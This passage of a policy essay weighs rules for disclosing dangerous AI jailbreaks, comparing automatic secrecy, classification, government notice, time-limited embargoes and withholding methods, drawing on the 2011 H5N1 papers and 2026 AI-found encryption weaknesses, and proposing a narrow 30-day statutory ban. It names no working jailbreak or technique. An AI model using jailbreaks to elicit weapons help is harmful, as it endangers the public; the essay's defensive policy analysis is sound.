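Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearing house to notify the relevant government bodies when it notifies developers. They also repeat a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher who has no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak may sell it on the black market. An embargo that ends with public credit and a reward gives such a person a reason to report it, whereas the only incentive under a secrecy law is the threat of prison.

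No single embargo length suits every jailbreak. A 90-day embargo would have been needlessly long for the reported Fable 5 technique, but could be too short for one that survives repeated repairs. The coordinating body could end the embargo early once someone had checked the repair, and extend it if the developer was still working on one. Each extension should require new evidence, because repeated extensions could otherwise make the secrecy permanent.

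A voluntary embargo has the same weakness as the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, because people who want to publish immediately can refuse to take part.

### Publishing the finding without the method

A finder can also announce that a flaw exists, explain who is at risk and what to do about it, and leave out the details an attacker would need. Biologists and the US government considered this approach in 2011.

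Two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The government asked a panel of outside advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review both. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, though it could not require this. The editors were willing to consider cuts but wanted the government to create a way for scientists who needed the details to get them.

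Nobody managed to set up such a system in time. Someone would have had to store the missing sections, decide which scientists had a legitimate need for them, and trust everyone who received them. Possible recipients included health laboratories in countries where H5N1 was infecting birds and people, because the details could help them recognise dangerous changes in their own samples. US export rules were also an obstacle. They exempt openly published research, so a withheld section could lose its exemption and need a licence before it went abroad.

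In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts in Geneva, who concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing censored versions quickly. The advisory board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts. By then Fouchier had made clear that ferrets had not died after catching his virus through the air, so it looked less dangerous than many people had assumed. The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government still made Fouchier get an export licence before he could send his final version to *Science*. Both papers were out by the end of June.

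A third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, so the episode did not settle whether openness was safe. It showed that withholding details requires an organisation to manage access to them, and that such an organisation is hard to build during a dispute. Managing access would be easier for most jailbreaks because fewer people need the withheld details. If a jailbreak works on three companies' hosted models, their safeguards teams need the string, as do a few outside testers who can check the fix. Many more people need it if the jailbreak works on an open-weight model that thousands of businesses run themselves.

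### The encryption discoveries of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some encryption in everyday use online was weaker than people had thought, and both told the US government. On December 2, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three federal agencies leading the response, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged industry to upgrade quickly. They did not name the affected systems or describe the attack.

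The remedy was to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026) told organisations the next day to "aggressively accelerate" that move. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the weaknesses did not affect the new standards. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

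Anthropic had just handled another discovery very differently. On November 30 it published a quantum attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. It had given the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and they released CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) alongside the attack, so readers had an expert explanation from the start. The cryptographers estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to work against even the smallest versions of the standards. Publication therefore put nobody in immediate danger. It still carried some risk, because they expected others to improve the attack, but it also gave defenders time to look for alternatives.

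A rule making "all data concerning" attacks on encryption secret from the moment it was created would have covered both discoveries. Because people could judge each discovery separately, Anthropic published the one nobody could use and withheld the other.

Withholding the method caused much confusion. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on December 2 that it was unclear whether the agencies were talking about the lattice research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery through classified channels. On December 3 its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice work, but would not say which algorithms it affected, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption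 warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one widely used method was broken, in the cryptographer's sense.

The official advice also gave clues. The NSA had published a list of encryption methods that operators of classified systems should remove, without saying that any of them was weak. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the secret might be an attack that ordinary computers could run on a common type of encryption. His guess may be wrong. Even if it is right, a rival laboratory that knew which system was weak would still have much to work out before it could break it. But the laboratory would know where to look, as Flyorov did in 1942 from the silence of the physics journals.

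Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He offers no evidence that it did, and acknowledges that only people with access to classified information can answer. But because the companies haven't given dates, it is harder for outsiders to check even how long the government has known about the AI discoveries. There is a good reason to hide the method, but attackers would learn much less from a date, although they might get a hint of how hard the search was.

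Three days after the announcement, it was too early to know whether keeping the method secret had protected anyone. The approach suits encryption because millions of organisations have to replace their own systems, which can take years, so officials had to warn them before the repairs were complete. The developer of a hosted model could repair it before announcing the jailbreak, and still withhold the string. An unrepaired jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like the encryption case, because every company running a copy needs a warning and advice on protecting it.

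### How the rules compare

The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements. They assume that each rule works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Test | Automatic secrecy | Classification by decision | Notice to government | Time-limited embargo | Details withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Starts after officials learn of the finding | Depends on the deadline, and does not stop publication | Usually starts with the report | Starts when the finder chooses to withhold |
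| Clarity to the finder | Poor, because finders must apply the definition themselves | Good, because the order names the finding | Good if only developers must report | Good, because there is an end date | Mixed, because it is hard to know how much to leave out |
| Effect on repair | Slows it unless the law allows sharing | Slows it for the few findings covered | Helps if officials warn other developers | Helps, because a deadline is coming | Little harm if developers get everything |
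| Risk of leaks | High over time, with many secrets and no end date | Lower, with fewer secrets | Adds a copy in government hands | Limited by the short period | Experts may work out the missing part |
| Risk of abuse or cover-up | High, for both developers and officials | Moderate, since courts can review each order | Moderate, since an agency may exploit the flaw | Low if publication follows | Moderate, since outsiders cannot check the claim |
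| Reach abroad | Weak | Weak | Depends on sharing with allies | Anyone can agree to it | Anyone can adopt it |

Automatic secrecy is better than the alternatives only in speed. An embargo is better at getting jailbreaks fixed and preventing cover-ups, and a researcher in Lahore who would ignore an American criminal law might still accept an embargo in return for credit and payment. Classification is useful mainly as a backup for the rare jailbreak that is still dangerous when an embargo ends.

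### The gap before anyone decides

The best argument for automatic secrecy is that advantage in speed. Suppose someone in Ohio finds a string that gets expert help with a biological weapon from a leading model, and wants to post it on X within the hour. No official has heard of it, the finder has signed nothing, and the developer has received no report. Classification, notice and a voluntary embargo would come too late. Only a rule that already applies can make the post illegal while the finder is deciding whether to publish.

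The rule can't physically stop someone from posting a jailbreak, so it works only by deterrence. It would not deter criminals, people outside the reach of US courts, or anonymous users who don't expect to be caught. Most careful researchers would report the jailbreak privately anyway. That leaves people who want attention or are angry with a developer but would not risk prison. Such people exist, since many jailbreakers already post their findings openly, and a single post could reach thousands of attackers. But a ban of a few weeks would deter them at the critical moment as well as a permanent one.

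### A minimal automatic rule

If Congress wanted to close this gap with as little secrecy as possible, it could restrict only a working jailbreak string for a model in public use. The restriction would apply only if the finder knew from their own tests that the string got expert-level help with many dangerous tasks in a named field, such as biological weapons or hacking. It would exempt anything already public, the fact that the jailbreak exists, and a general explanation of why it works. Some dangerous jailbreaking techniques would remain unrestricted, but a rule covering them would be much harder for finders to understand and for judges to uphold.

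The finder could send the string without permission to any developer whose model might be affected, a coordinating body or a designated agency. They could also show it to a lawyer and to an expert who could check the result. Developers could share it with each other and with their foreign engineers, so the statute would have to override any export rule that treated such sharing as an export. The statute should also require developers to acknowledge each report and try to repair the flaw, because otherwise the finder's silence would mainly protect a negligent company.

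The restriction would end automatically when the developer blocked the string or after 30 days, whichever came first. Suppose again that attackers independently find a given jailbreak at a rate of 0.10 a month. If the repair takes half a month, a 30-day limit and permanent secrecy both keep the jailbreak from attackers for an average of about half a month before the repair. If the repair takes six months, permanent secrecy keeps it from them for an average of about 4.5 months, but a 30-day limit does so for only 0.95 months if the finder then publishes the string.

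Some cases would therefore need an extension. The government would have to ask a court for one before the 30 days ran out and prove that the string still worked and gave attackers serious help they could not get elsewhere. The judge would have to rule within days and set a new end date. If the government did not go to court, the finder could publish.

A 30-day ban on posting dangerous jailbreak strings would be close to an embargo imposed by statute. A court might strike it down because it would still restrict speech before anyone had examined the finding, but it would be much more likely to survive than permanent secrecy because it is narrow and brief. Whether it would be worth passing depends on how many people would post a dangerous string today but would obey the ban, and nobody has measured that.
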